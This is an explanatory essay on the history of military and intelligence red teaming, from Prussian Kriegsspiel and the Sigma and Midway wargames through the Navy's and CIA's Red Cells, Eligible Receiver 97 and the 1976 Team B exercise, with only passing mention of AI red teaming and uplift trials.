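# Military and intelligence red teaming, and what AI testing took from it

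## What is a red team, and where did the practice come from?

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, assumptions or defences. Often the group plays an enemy. For example, officers take the part of the opposing army in an exercise, or hired specialists break into a company's network with its permission. A red team can also work on paper, arguing against an intelligence judgement or looking for weak points in a plan. The practice grew out of military wargames dating back about two centuries. Intelligence agencies, police forces, airport security services and businesses have since adopted it.

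Companies that build AI models now use the term "red teaming" too. AI red teaming means attempts by people or programs to make an AI system behave harmfully or fail. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

### The roles in a wargame

Suppose a navy commander wants to know whether a plan to land troops on an island would work. The commander commissions a war game as its sponsor, the person or body that sets a red team's terms and receives its findings. The officers who wrote the plan play it out as the blue team, the side whose plan, force or system is being challenged. The red team, a smaller group, commands the island's defenders. The controllers, called the white cell, set the rules, tell each side only what it could know in reality, and decide what happens when the forces meet. These colours are fairly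 standard. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) lists the same three, plus a green team for blue's allies and a brown team for parties that start out on neither side.

Suppose the red team, playing the enemy, mines the approach to a harbour where the blue team plans to land troops, and blue's plan didn't consider mines. Under free play, red can choose its own moves and possibly win. The white cell, which referees the exercise, works out how many ships the mines sink, and blue continues with the rest. Without free play, a controller may tell red to remove the mines because the landing has to happen. That can be sensible if the troops only need to practise landing, but if the commander wanted to test the plan, it discards the result of the test.

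The Japanese navy did something close to this in May 1942, when it spent four days testing its plans for Midway and beyond in war games. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, tells the story as a warning in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they hurt the Japanese side. When someone asked how the main carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague, and nobody prepared a better one afterward. The following month American carriers did appear there, and the operation failed badly. Many officers at the games had thought the plan underrated the enemy but hadn't said so.

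### From Kriegsspiel to the Sigma games

By then, officers had been playing such games for more than a century. The modern form began in early nineteenth-century Prussia as Kriegsspiel ("wargame"), and the Prussian army used it to try out tactics during its wars of the 1860s and 1870s. It had reached the American forces, especially the Navy, by 1884, according to the historical introduction to *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public Hoover Institution event on wargames.

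Between 1923 and 1935, the US Naval War College ran a series of games to explore what aircraft carriers could do. Naval strategists at the time saw carriers as support for battleships, but the games showed that carriers could act on their own. According to the Defense Science Board, this affected what the Navy bought, so it still had a carrier fleet to fight with after losing its battleships at Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that nothing in the Pacific war had surprised him except kamikaze tactics, because the college had played the war through so thoroughly. Neither piece of evidence is strong, because Nimitz was looking back on a victory and the board was picking examples of success, without trying to separate the games' influence from everything else that shaped the fleet.

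None of these players would have called themselves a red team. In an interview with The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, Micah Zenko, author of the 2015 book *Red Team*, dates the term to the 1960s and says "red" refers to the Soviet Red Army. The term came into use as analysts at Harvard, the RAND Corporation and Robert McNamara's Pentagon used games to study an adversary they had incomplete information about.

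RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, had already built two "Cold War Games" in the mid-1950s, one designed by its mathematicians and the other by its social scientists. The mathematicians tried to quantify political behaviour and exclude the players' judgement. In one of their games, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists let players use their judgement in role, under much freer rules, and their game never escalated to nuclear war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two games, attributes the difference to realism, arguing that players who felt the weight of their decisions became cautious. That may be right, but the rules and the players also differed, and comparing two games cannot separate these causes. The contrast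 still illustrates how much a game's designers can settle before anyone makes a move.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department adopted the social scientists' model. Political-military games of this kind also led to the Pentagon's Sigma series, ten games held between 1962 and 1967 on the conflict in Southeast Asia. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, one of them lasted four days in April 1964 and had three teams of about 15 players each. The blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, the red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and the yellow team played communist China. A control team (another name for the white cell) handed out an opening scenario, and the teams replied in writing with the military and political moves of the governments they were playing.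 Control then judged the consequences, updated the scenario and asked for another round. A game usually covered two to four months of imagined time, and at the end everyone met to argue over the outcome.

Some of the players in Sigma II-64, held in September of the same year, were very senior. The blue side included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy; the director of the CIA, John McCone; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Earle Wheeler; and the chief of staff of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played Ho Chi Minh, and Ray Cline of the CIA represented China's aims. Other games used lower-ranking players. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes players ranging from lieutenant colonels to major generals, along with civilians of similar standing. The red players known by name from Sigma II-64 were all American officials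 imagining how Asian communists would act, so they could easily have made the error of mirror-imaging, which is assuming that an opponent thinks as you do.

Red still seems to have played the part well. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) found much the same result across the series despite changes of scenario, rules and players. Blue bombed, North Vietnam absorbed the bombing, and the war dragged on while support at home became a problem. The 1962 red team said its "objective was to win even though it might take years".

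Some of the praise for the games' foresight goes too far. The scenario that the staff of Sigma II-64 wrote before play began included a Marine landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real one. The Hoover Institution event credited the games with foreseeing the landing, but it was a good guess by the scenario writers and did not come from red's play.

The warnings had little effect. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk citing a game as a reason not to bomb the North, and McCone also lost confidence in bombing. LeMay, Bundy and Secretary of Defense McNamara attacked the games as useless and biased. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results ever went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

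### What the Defense Science Board found in 2003

By 2003 the Pentagon had enough red teams for the Defense Science Board to review them, and the board's chairman called their record "mixed at best". The board's task force took a broad view, on which a red team is distinguished by deliberately challenging the organisation that created it, though the task force conceded that the boundary with other management tools is not sharp. It named three types of red team.

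A surrogate adversary plays an opponent, or looks for technical ways to defeat a system as an opponent might. Examples include the opposing forces (OPFOR) that play the enemy in exercises at the Army's training centres.

A devil's advocate criticises an organisation's assumptions and plans and sometimes proposes alternatives. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official with that title argued against candidates for sainthood. The board's example was the 1998 committee on ballistic missile threats, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, which looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. Rumsfeld was secretary of defense by the time the board wrote, and its recommendations were for him, so its praise for the committee should be discounted slightly. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small standing unit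 to write contrary assessments. A popular story misdescribes this as a "tenth man" rule, under which one person must dissent whenever nine agree.

The third type is an independent source of judgement, typically an advisory board of people who have held senior posts in industry or government. The term "red team" is used much more loosely here than for the officers defending the island, since a board that gives its sponsor feedback may never oppose anything.

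According to the task force, a red team can fail by being too close to the people it serves or too far from them. If it is too close, the bureaucracy may capture it, or it may give up its independence by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. If it is cut off from the decision or from blue, everyone treats it as just another outside critic. Some teams do not take the assignment seriously, and on this point task force members added that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams themselves. Others leak their findings and lose the confidence of the decision makers. Teams that play an adversary may also fail through mirror-imaging or because they lack the people or money to challenge blue.

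The task force thought that an organisation's culture might matter most to effective red teaming, and observed that those most in need of a red team often have a culture hostile to one. It next listed top cover, the protection of a red team by a senior official who can make others consider its findings. Relatedly, the team should be independent but accountable, and there should be a process in which somebody seriously considers its findings while there is still time to act. The task force also wanted red and blue to interact closely, so that blue comes out of the exercise with sharper skills or a better plan. It wanted staff chosen with unusual care, since many talented people lack the temperament for the work. It considered timing important too, because sponsors tend to call in a red team after the money has been spent, but a heavy-handed challenge at the start can kill a promising idea.

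Independence and interaction with blue are both on that list, and they conflict. The task force saw managing this trade-off as a large part of the job. Some of the missile defence programme's red teams worked out what countermeasures an enemy might build. They had hardly any contact with blue, and their work tended to have little effect on the programme. Others looked for weaknesses in the American system itself, which required a continuous and detailed exchange with blue. The task force's impression was that this exchange had been hard to establish and maintain.

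The Navy did better with a programme that had looked for weaknesses in its ballistic missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its red team could see the details of the submarine programme, criticise freely, and go directly to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order changes. Later doctrine put more weight on separation. A US Joint Doctrine Note, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, would keep red teams organisationally, physically and intellectually apart from the intelligence staff, and would have different people approve their products.

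Zenko came to similar conclusions from interviews with more than 200 people. At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for the book *Red Team*, Zenko named the three most important practices: the boss must want the red team, the team must be neither controlled by the organisation nor isolated from it, and the organisation must be willing to act on bad news. The case Zenko found most heartbreaking was the Federal Aviation Administration's red team, which in the 1990s used crude methods to smuggle test items through airport security and succeeded everywhere it tried. The team reported this to its superiors, but the agency could send a letter or impose a small fine, which arbitration then cut to almost nothing. Security barely improved before the attacks of September 2001, though Zenko acknowledges that acting on the reports might not have prevented them.

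Both accounts rest on what practitioners remember and believe. Neither compares red teams that had these advantages with similar ones that lacked them. But they agree on a good deal, and the board's report yields six working habits to look for in any later kind of testing. Independence, top cover and a process for acting on findings come from its list of attributes. Adversary modelling is the remedy for mirror-imaging, which is on its list of failures. Access comes from the principles of the submarine programme, and free play comes from the board's complaint that Millennium Challenge 2002, a large military experiment, was supposed to allow it but did not.

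| Habit | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Red does not answer to the people whose work it is challenging | Red reports what it thinks the sponsor wants |
| Adversary modelling | Red acts with the aims, methods and resources of a particular opponent | Red fights the way blue would |
| Access | Red knows as much about the target as the question calls for | Red misses flaws that only a closer look would reveal |
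| Free play | Red chooses its own moves and can win | The test becomes a demonstration |
| Top cover | A senior official protects red and makes others consider its findings | Managers ignore red or punish it |
| A process for acting on findings | Someone with authority responds while the plan can still change | The findings sit in an inbox |

A sponsor may have reason to limit a red team's access. The board called access a control variable that the sponsor could raise or lower, and the missile defence programme sometimes lowered it on purpose. One of its red teams consisted entirely of British citizens, who had no direct contact with blue and learned what they could from unclassified American sources and from foreign ones. Another effort gave a problem, but no classified information about the American system, to groups of about six young officers and civilians, most of them recent engineering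 graduates. They used commercial software, ordinary machine tools and off-the-shelf electronics to design countermeasures, which they often built. Several of these flew in actual tests. There were more than a dozen such projects, but the task force could not tell whether they had made much difference to the programme.

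## How did red cells and opposing forces imitate an enemy?

Adversary emulation means acting with the aims, methods and resources of a particular opponent. Whoever sets up such a test has to decide who plays the opponent, what they may know about the target and what they may use against it. American forces and agencies have made these choices very differently, which affected what each test could find.

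### Opposing forces at the training centres

The most routine kind of emulation happens at training centres, where a resident opposing force (OPFOR) fights visiting units. The Army's National Training Center, in California's Mojave Desert, has worked this way since the early 1980s. During the Cold War its OPFOR played a Soviet regiment, learning Soviet tactics and driving vehicles altered to look Soviet. Both sides fired lasers instead of ammunition, and sensors registered the hits. Controllers followed the battle and afterwards explained to the visiting unit what had gone wrong. The Defense Science Board also lists the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center and the bases at Nellis, Fallon and Key West, where Air Force and Navy personnel play the enemy.

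The Mojave OPFOR had a reputation for beating its visitors. Part of its advantage came from fighting over the same ground month after month, which no Soviet regiment would have done. This does little harm in training, because a somewhat too capable enemy still sharpens the visitors' skills, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who used the results to forecast a war. The battles mainly change the visiting unit, which makes its early mistakes against lasers instead of live fire.

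When the Soviet Union collapsed, the OPFOR lost the army it had been copying. In 1999 the US Army set up an office in its training command, called the Red Franchise, to describe the conditions in which American forces might have to fight over the next two decades. The office relied heavily on outside experts and had a lot of independence from the people who used its work. It wrote a manual on how the opposing forces at several centres should be made up and behave. The board thought this kind of general picture was more useful than specific threats for planning a future army. But an enemy built this way is harder to check for realism, because no actual army has to behave like it.

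### The Navy's Red Cell

A red cell is a small standing unit that plays an enemy or writes deliberately contrary analysis. The US Navy formed one, called Red Cell, in early 1984 because Vice Admiral James Lyons thought personnel at its bases were complacent about terrorism. Lyons gave the job to Richard Marcinko, who had recently commanded SEAL Team Six, an elite commando unit. Thirteen of Red Cell's fourteen members came from that unit, and the other was a Marine trained in reconnaissance. They answered directly to Lyons.

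Red Cell played terrorist groups that it had invented. In the spring of 1985, at the naval station in Norfolk, Virginia, it called itself the Victoria Liberation Front, planted dummy explosives on a ship and several aircraft, and took the base commander hostage. In June, at the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, members took a small boat flying the Soviet flag close enough to photograph the dry docks, and others planted mock charges in the control room of an attack submarine. That September, while President Reagan was on holiday in California, Red Cell got into the Point Mugu naval station and left a stolen vehicle loaded with dummy bombs beside Air Force One. Many of these details come from Marcinko's memoir, *Rogue Warrior*, so they are the attackers' version of events.

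Few terrorist groups in 1985 could have assembled thirteen veterans of SEAL Team Six who knew from long experience how a naval base works, so a base that failed against them might still have stopped a weaker group. But some of what they did was not difficult. Sailing past a submarine base under a Soviet flag takes more nerve than skill, and their success in doing it is evidence of complacency at the base, regardless of who was aboard.

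Red Cell also showed what can go wrong when nobody restrains the team playing the enemy. In March 1986, during an exercise at the Seal Beach weapons station in California, members abducted the base's civilian security chief, Robert Sheridan, outside his home. They held him for 30 hours in a motel, where they stripped him, beat him and pushed his head under water. Sheridan sued the government. The abduction might have exposed a gap in security, but the Navy could not have learned anything from the beating. Controllers are there partly to prevent such treatment, but by one account Marcinko telephoned the captors and encouraged them to be rougher.

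It is much easier to find out how Red Cell got into the bases than what the Navy fixed afterwards. After an argument at the New London debriefing, the base commander sent Lyons a letter of complaint. Lyons left in September 1985 to command the Pacific Fleet, and Marcinko later alleged that the promotion was meant to deprive the unit of its protector. The Navy eventually relieved Marcinko, who then faced charges of conspiracy, conflict of interest and misappropriating funds. He called this revenge by embarrassed superiors. A senior Navy official told *People* magazine that there was no vendetta and that the Navy generally thought well of Red Cell.

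### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Pentagon ran a similar test against computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, supplied the red team. Much about the exercise remains secret, but Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructed a good part of it from declassified documents.

The NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies towards their countries. In the first phase, they attacked power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. In the second, they attacked the military's telephones, fax machines and computers, starting with Pacific Command, to make it hard for generals to see what was happening and for the president to respond with force. In the third, physical phase, people playing North Korean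 special forces and Iranians hijacked a real ship at sea, and the scenario included attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with hostages. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses.

The red team had no inside information. It scouted its targets thoroughly, then used off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools publicly available on the internet. It showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure, and it broke into Defense Department networks. It gained full administrative control on more than 36 government networks and could forge e-mails that seemed to come from legitimate senders. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the blue team was on the run by the third day and that the red team had done only about 30% of what it could have.

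Limiting the team to freely available software was a good design choice. If such software was enough to disrupt military command, the Pentagon couldn't assume that only a rich and advanced state could do it. But the team's members were specialists from one of the most capable signals intelligence agencies in the world, and North Korea or Cuba may not have been able to field equally skilled people in 1997. So the exercise was better evidence of how weak the networks were than of what those three countries could do.

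The exercise ended on 13 June. Declassified slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, list briefings on the result for the heads of the combatant commands on 25 June, the presidential commission on critical infrastructure on 26 June, the armed services on 2 July and the secretary of defense on 3 July. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which became US Cyber Command after several reorganisations. The exercise also sped up plans for a system of alert levels for computer attacks.

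Martelle says that the exercise led directly to the new command. The exercise probably deserves much of the credit, but a real intrusion known as Solar Sunrise exposed the same weakness in the military's response only months later. Much of the record is also public because members of the red team wanted it to be. Michael Sare, the Navy captain who led the team, filed the request that got eight of the documents declassified.

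Some of the lessons had more to do with blue's organisation than with software. In memos about the exercise, a Marine general named Byron observed that it was hard to tell ordinary crime from a directed attack, and so hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond. According to the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021), another document described how the department's technical staff was shrinking while the area they had to cover grew.

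### The CIA's Red Cell

The CIA's Red Cell shares a name with Marcinko's unit but does not carry out break-ins. George Tenet, then the agency's director, created it within a day or two of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Time's *Failures of Intelligence* reported about a year later that Tenet had feared the agency's officers were not being creative enough. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the instruction was to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable.

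After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal devil's advocate for the intelligence agencies. According to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a history in the CIA's journal, the proposal never led to a decision to create one, but the lessons of the failure helped lead to the Red Cell.

The Red Cell members who played the enemy were mostly analysts writing at desks. An account on the blog Isegoria describes the early group as a mix of junior and senior CIA analysts, an NSA analyst and a CIA case officer (someone who recruits and runs spies), all picked for their creativity and unusual way of thinking as well as their analytical ability. They wrote three-page memos. In one, "The View from Usama's Cave", they speculated about what Osama bin Laden was thinking, and in another they considered how he might try to sink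 the American economy. Some senior analysts resented having non-experts question their work, and others later admitted that they had envied the Red Cell's freedom.

The cell's remit later widened from terrorist threats to most regions and subjects, according to *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* (2021) by Clement, a senior manager of CIA analysis from 2005 to 2013. Two of its memos from 2010 are public. In one, the cell asked what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. In the other, it warned against relying on public apathy to keep West European governments in the Afghan war. Both memos are examples of alternative analysis, not of playing an enemy. Alternative analysis tests an accepted judgement by building or arguing for another one.

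It is hard to say what the memos changed. A break-in produces a result no one can dispute, but a memo about what bin Laden might be thinking can be useful even if no one can point to a decision it altered. Clement wrote in September 2021 that the unit was still challenging assumptions and offering other perspectives. There has been no clear public confirmation since then of whether it still exists. Robert Ovelmen, one of its first chiefs, co-wrote a piece that The Cipher Brief published in September 2026. *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026) draws lessons from the unit for a period it describes as just as uncertain as 2001.

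### Predicting the enemy or probing the system

Red teams can study terrorists and hackers because they already exist. Missile defence is harder to test, because it has to work against an enemy that has seen the American system and built something to get past it. By 2003 the Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors had been using red teams on this problem for almost two decades. The Defense Science Board described most of this work as either threat-based, where the red team worked out an enemy's countermeasures, or capability-based, where it looked for weaknesses in the American system.

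A threat-based team assumes that an American defence exists and describes sets of countermeasures that an adversary might deploy in the near, middle or far term. This mainly requires knowledge of the enemy, so these teams could work apart from blue. The programme distinguished "design-to" threats, which came from intelligence and which the system had to be built to defeat, from "evaluate-to" threats, against which engineers would only assess it. Red's predictions generally went into the "evaluate-to" group. The designers could therefore acknowledge a clever countermeasure without having to change anything, which largely explains why these teams had so little effect.

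A capability-based team wants to know both what the blue system can do and what its designers have assumed about the threat. Suppose the designers have assumed that an attacker would never fire two kinds of missile at once. An outsider couldn't learn this from the published specifications, because it is only in the designers' heads and working papers. The design also keeps changing, so a weakness that red found in the spring may be gone by the autumn, or the repair may have created a new one. Red therefore needs a continuous exchange with blue rather than a single briefing at the start.

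To keep such an exchange going, the agency's director in 2003 was limiting the red team's work to certain critical issues and using a high-profile white team to get information moving between the two sides. The Air Force's red team seems to have handled this contact better. It estimated what future adversaries could do, partly from open literature, and had the money and authority to run its own field tests. It also worked with the blue team on fixes and told the intelligence agencies what to look for if an adversary tried to acquire a given capability. It considered its work successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. In some cases, the Air Force limited initial production, and a later upgrade produced a better product.

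The board thought the 1998 commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had perhaps done more than any other outside effort to change how managers ran missile defence. Congress had created the commission, so the programme's managers did not control its terms. The board credited it with making the organisation more willing to accept red-team work that went beyond cautious extrapolation from what intelligence agencies had observed. The programme also received what the board called "free red teaming" from critics nobody had commissioned. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed photographs and other evidence of how well Patriot missiles had intercepted their targets in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a technical evaluation of countermeasures to the planned national system.

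### Thirty years of testing submarines

The Navy's programme for its missile submarines had the access that the capability-based teams in missile defence struggled to get. Its red team began by looking for ways the Soviet Union might threaten the submarines, which are meant to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. The Defense Science Board counted the programme among the Pentagon's oldest red-team efforts.

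The programme's questions changed a good deal over the three decades to 2003. In the 1970s and 1980s the submarines had to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange. After the Cold War, planners thought about survival over days or months. From the mid-1980s the programme put more effort into evaluating what the intelligence agencies had found, and later it took up terrorism and the security of submarines in port. The Navy's own submarine hunters were what the board called a "shadow" customer, because a method that might find an American submarine might also find a Soviet one. Part of the Navy therefore always had a reason to welcome evidence that American submarines could be found.

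The board attributed the programme's long life largely to principles that hardly changed, even as it took on new questions. Besides access, independence and a direct line to a senior official, the programme had a national purpose that everyone recognised, adequate and steady funding, and highly competent people. It worked closely with the intelligence agencies but was not subordinate to them. The board had no similar programme without these features to compare it with, and it did not list the vulnerabilities found or repaired. The submarines' importance alone may explain much of the steady funding. But missile defence was also a well-funded national priority, and its red teams fared worse, which suggests that access and the direct line to a senior official helped.

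### Testers who knew little on purpose

A sponsor sometimes has good reason to give a red team almost no access. In 1992 an earlier Defense Science Board task force worried that experts on missile defence were neglecting simple countermeasures that a country without much expertise might try. The missile defence programme responded with the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, based at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, in which small groups of young engineers built countermeasures with commercial tools.

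This red team programme excluded anyone with special knowledge of missile defence countermeasures, whereas most red teams want the best experts they can get. It also brought in new people for each mission so that no one stayed long enough to become an expert. The Defense Science Board still called the flight tests of their devices successful.

The Livermore weapons laboratory in California had tried a similar idea in the 1960s. It wanted to know whether a small group in an "Nth country", meaning whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons, could design one from public information. The laboratory recruited three young physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work, who worked mostly in pairs and could use only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists calculated the result and sent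 it back. After about three years they had produced a design on paper that the laboratory considered credible. The experiment tested only the design step of a weapons programme, because the physicists did not have to obtain any materials or build anything.

When testers are chosen for their lack of knowledge, the sponsor learns more if they succeed than if they fail. If a few newcomers can solve the problem from public sources, a government with more people and more time very probably can too. If they fail, the sponsor learns little, since a better-informed group might have succeeded. Even a success needs careful interpretation, because the Livermore physicists had excellent American training and specialists who answered their experimental questions reliably, and a real newcomer to nuclear weapons might have had neither. AI uplift trials, which compare how well people do a harmful or proxy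 task with and without an AI model, also often use novices.

### Mirror-imaging

The submarine programme largely avoided mirror-imaging because it judged threats by physical principles and by what was feasible at sea, without having to guess how a Soviet admiral would think. A team that has to predict an enemy's choices can't avoid it that way. An American officer told to command the enemy's forces may make moves that are sensible by American standards, with an American's idea of acceptable losses and of when to stop, and the blue side may not notice the mistake because it shares the same assumptions.

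One remedy is to choose players who differ from blue. The missile defence programme did this with its all-British team, though a British engineer may not think about the problem very differently. The CIA's Red Cell recruited people who thought in unusual ways, but the senior analyst Carmen Medina thought that in its early days it was "way too masculine and way too white" and so missed perspectives from the developing world. Her objection is serious because the unit's main task at the time was to imagine al-Qaeda's plans.

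In 1945 the British had little need to imitate an enemy, because they had captured the German air defence command in Denmark intact. In June and July they flew full-scale mock raids against it to find out how well their electronic countermeasures had worked. But no German fighters flew, and most of the operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked them during the war. The Defense Science Board still counted the operation a success, since the British learned a lot about their own equipment.

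The real enemy is usually not available, so red has to work from what the enemy has written and done. In 2003 the board recommended setting up teams to study what other countries and armed groups were learning from the American campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. It suggested starting with about half a dozen of these countries and groups, chosen for their different motives and capabilities. Each would have two teams studying it, one for strategic and operational responses and the other for operational and tactical ones. The intelligence agencies would take part, but the board regarded their work as only one of the inputs.

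This approach depends on access to the enemy's own writing. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, draws on dozens of unclassified wargames at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere, and argues that anyone who plays China needs a thorough knowledge of the Chinese military's texts on how to fight. Those texts are becoming scarce. Many of the authoritative ones predate the military's reorganisation, and in February 2025 China tightened its rules on publishing military information online. Newer articles tend to be vague about wartime use or full of political jargon, so analysts infer how China would use drones or AI in a campaign from books that barely consider them. Good analysts can reach different conclusions from the same fragments, and Morris expects weaker ones to fall back on mirror-imaging. Morris proposes that the US government resume publishing translations of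 foreign military writing, perhaps through the Library of Congress.

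## What did the Team B exercise of 1976 show about outside analysts?

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, look for errors in its work on Soviet nuclear forces. The main error they reported was mirror-imaging. Team B had the same secret evidence as the government's own analysts but drew much darker conclusions. The exercise is the best-known case of competitive analysis, which means giving two separate groups the same evidence and comparing their conclusions. Many of the team's claims can now be checked because the CIA has declassified the main report and some Soviet records have become available.

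### Why critics distrusted the estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies on an important question. In the 1970s the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued these estimates, and agencies that disagreed could record a dissent, often in a footnote. The relevant estimate, NIE 11-3/8, appeared towards the end of each year, in time for the new defence budget. It covered the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, how they would probably grow over about ten years, and what they were for. Its drafters were not supposed to compare them with American forces.

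Around 1960 these estimates greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which led to public alarm about a "missile gap". A few years later they were too low. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, writes in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, when the Soviets had 1,371. Even Air Force intelligence, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, had expected no more than 900. The analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

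Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear strategist, made this case publicly in 1974. According to *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), he presented evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated, while most people still remembered the missile gap and thought they exaggerated. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The revision hurt the agency's reputation, although most of the increase came from a higher estimate of what Soviet weapons cost to make, which suggested an inefficient arms industry more than a larger arsenal.

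### How the experiment worked

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and former officials, pushed for an outside review. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a competitive analysis to President Ford. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted and suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then succeeded Colby, agreed.

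The exercise had three outside panels, which studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on strategic objectives. Team A consisted of the government analysts who were already writing that year's estimate under Howard Stoertz, the official responsible for it.

Accounts differ on who chose the outsiders. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that members of the advisory board had taken an active role. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian of Russia who led the objectives panel, says that the CIA did the recruiting. According to Pipes, the agency tried two other people for his job first. It then gave him a list of possible members, from which he took two, and approved seven of the nine others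 he suggested.

In its report, declassified as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The ten members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense; Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official. Their instructions favoured the same view. They were to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed and, if so, to explain why the estimates had gone wrong. When Pipes asked whether the panel should act as judges or as advocates, CIA officials replied that if it disagreed with the estimate, it should make the strongest case it could.

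The CIA gave Team B the data that Team A was using and other material it requested, though members had to read the most sensitive items at the agency's headquarters. Team B had twelve weeks, which its members considered too short. The two teams worked separately until they exchanged drafts in late October, and on 5 November they met in a crowded room at CIA headquarters. Stoertz let junior analysts open for Team A. Pipes recalls that one of them had barely begun to criticise Team B's draft when a member of Team B asked a question, and the analyst sat open-mouthed, unable to answer. The silence is poor evidence about Soviet missiles, because the analyst was young and facing generals and ambassadors. The Senate committee blamed the agencies for this mismatch.

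On 2 December both teams presented their findings to the advisory board. Pipes was astonished to hear Team A give an estimate that he thought agreed with Team B on every essential point. Garthoff thinks the exercise changed little, although it made some of the CIA's statements more cautious. The committee also rejected a press report that Team B had reversed the estimate. The final text supports Garthoff and the committee. All the military intelligence services dissented because they thought it too mild, and the State Department's analysts dissented because they thought parts of it too alarming. If Team A had conceded everything, the military services would have had little reason to object.

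### What Team B concluded

Team B thought that the CIA relied too heavily on data from satellites and listening posts, which showed what weapons the Soviets had but not why they wanted them. It argued that analysts had neglected Soviet military writing and used American ideas to explain Soviet motives. Because most Americans believed that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, the estimates treated the Soviet arsenal as a deterrent. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were determined to gain as much superiority as they could. In its view, they might expect to have enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

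The charge of mirror-imaging was partly right. In 1960 the estimates put the Soviet requirement for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kind aimed at Europe and Asia, at 250 launchers, but the force eventually reached 709. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and didn't see why Moscow would want so many others. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging that critics of the practice failed to recognise, though Team B recognised something close to it. Its members noticed that the 1969 estimate had separated "peripheral" from intercontinental forces because the Pentagon sorted its own forces that way, and called this "unabashed mirror-imaging".

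Team B sometimes made the same mistake. The agencies were arguing about whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was meant to attack the United States. Team B replied that its range mattered less than it seemed, because tanker aircraft could refuel it in flight, and noted that the United States planned to use its own FB-111 bomber this way. The panel admitted that the Soviets had few tankers, had practised little refuelling and kept the bombers at bases suited to nearer targets. This evidence of Soviet intentions proved a better guide than the American comparison, since the Soviets deployed the Backfire for missions around their own borders.

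Few of the panel's forecasts included both a number and a date. The clearest was about Backfire production. The outcomes in the table come from Garthoff.

| Subject | Team B's position in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | There were 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would continue apace | The Soviets deployed none |
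| SS-20, a shorter-range missile | The Soviets would keep the option of converting it to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold back strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |
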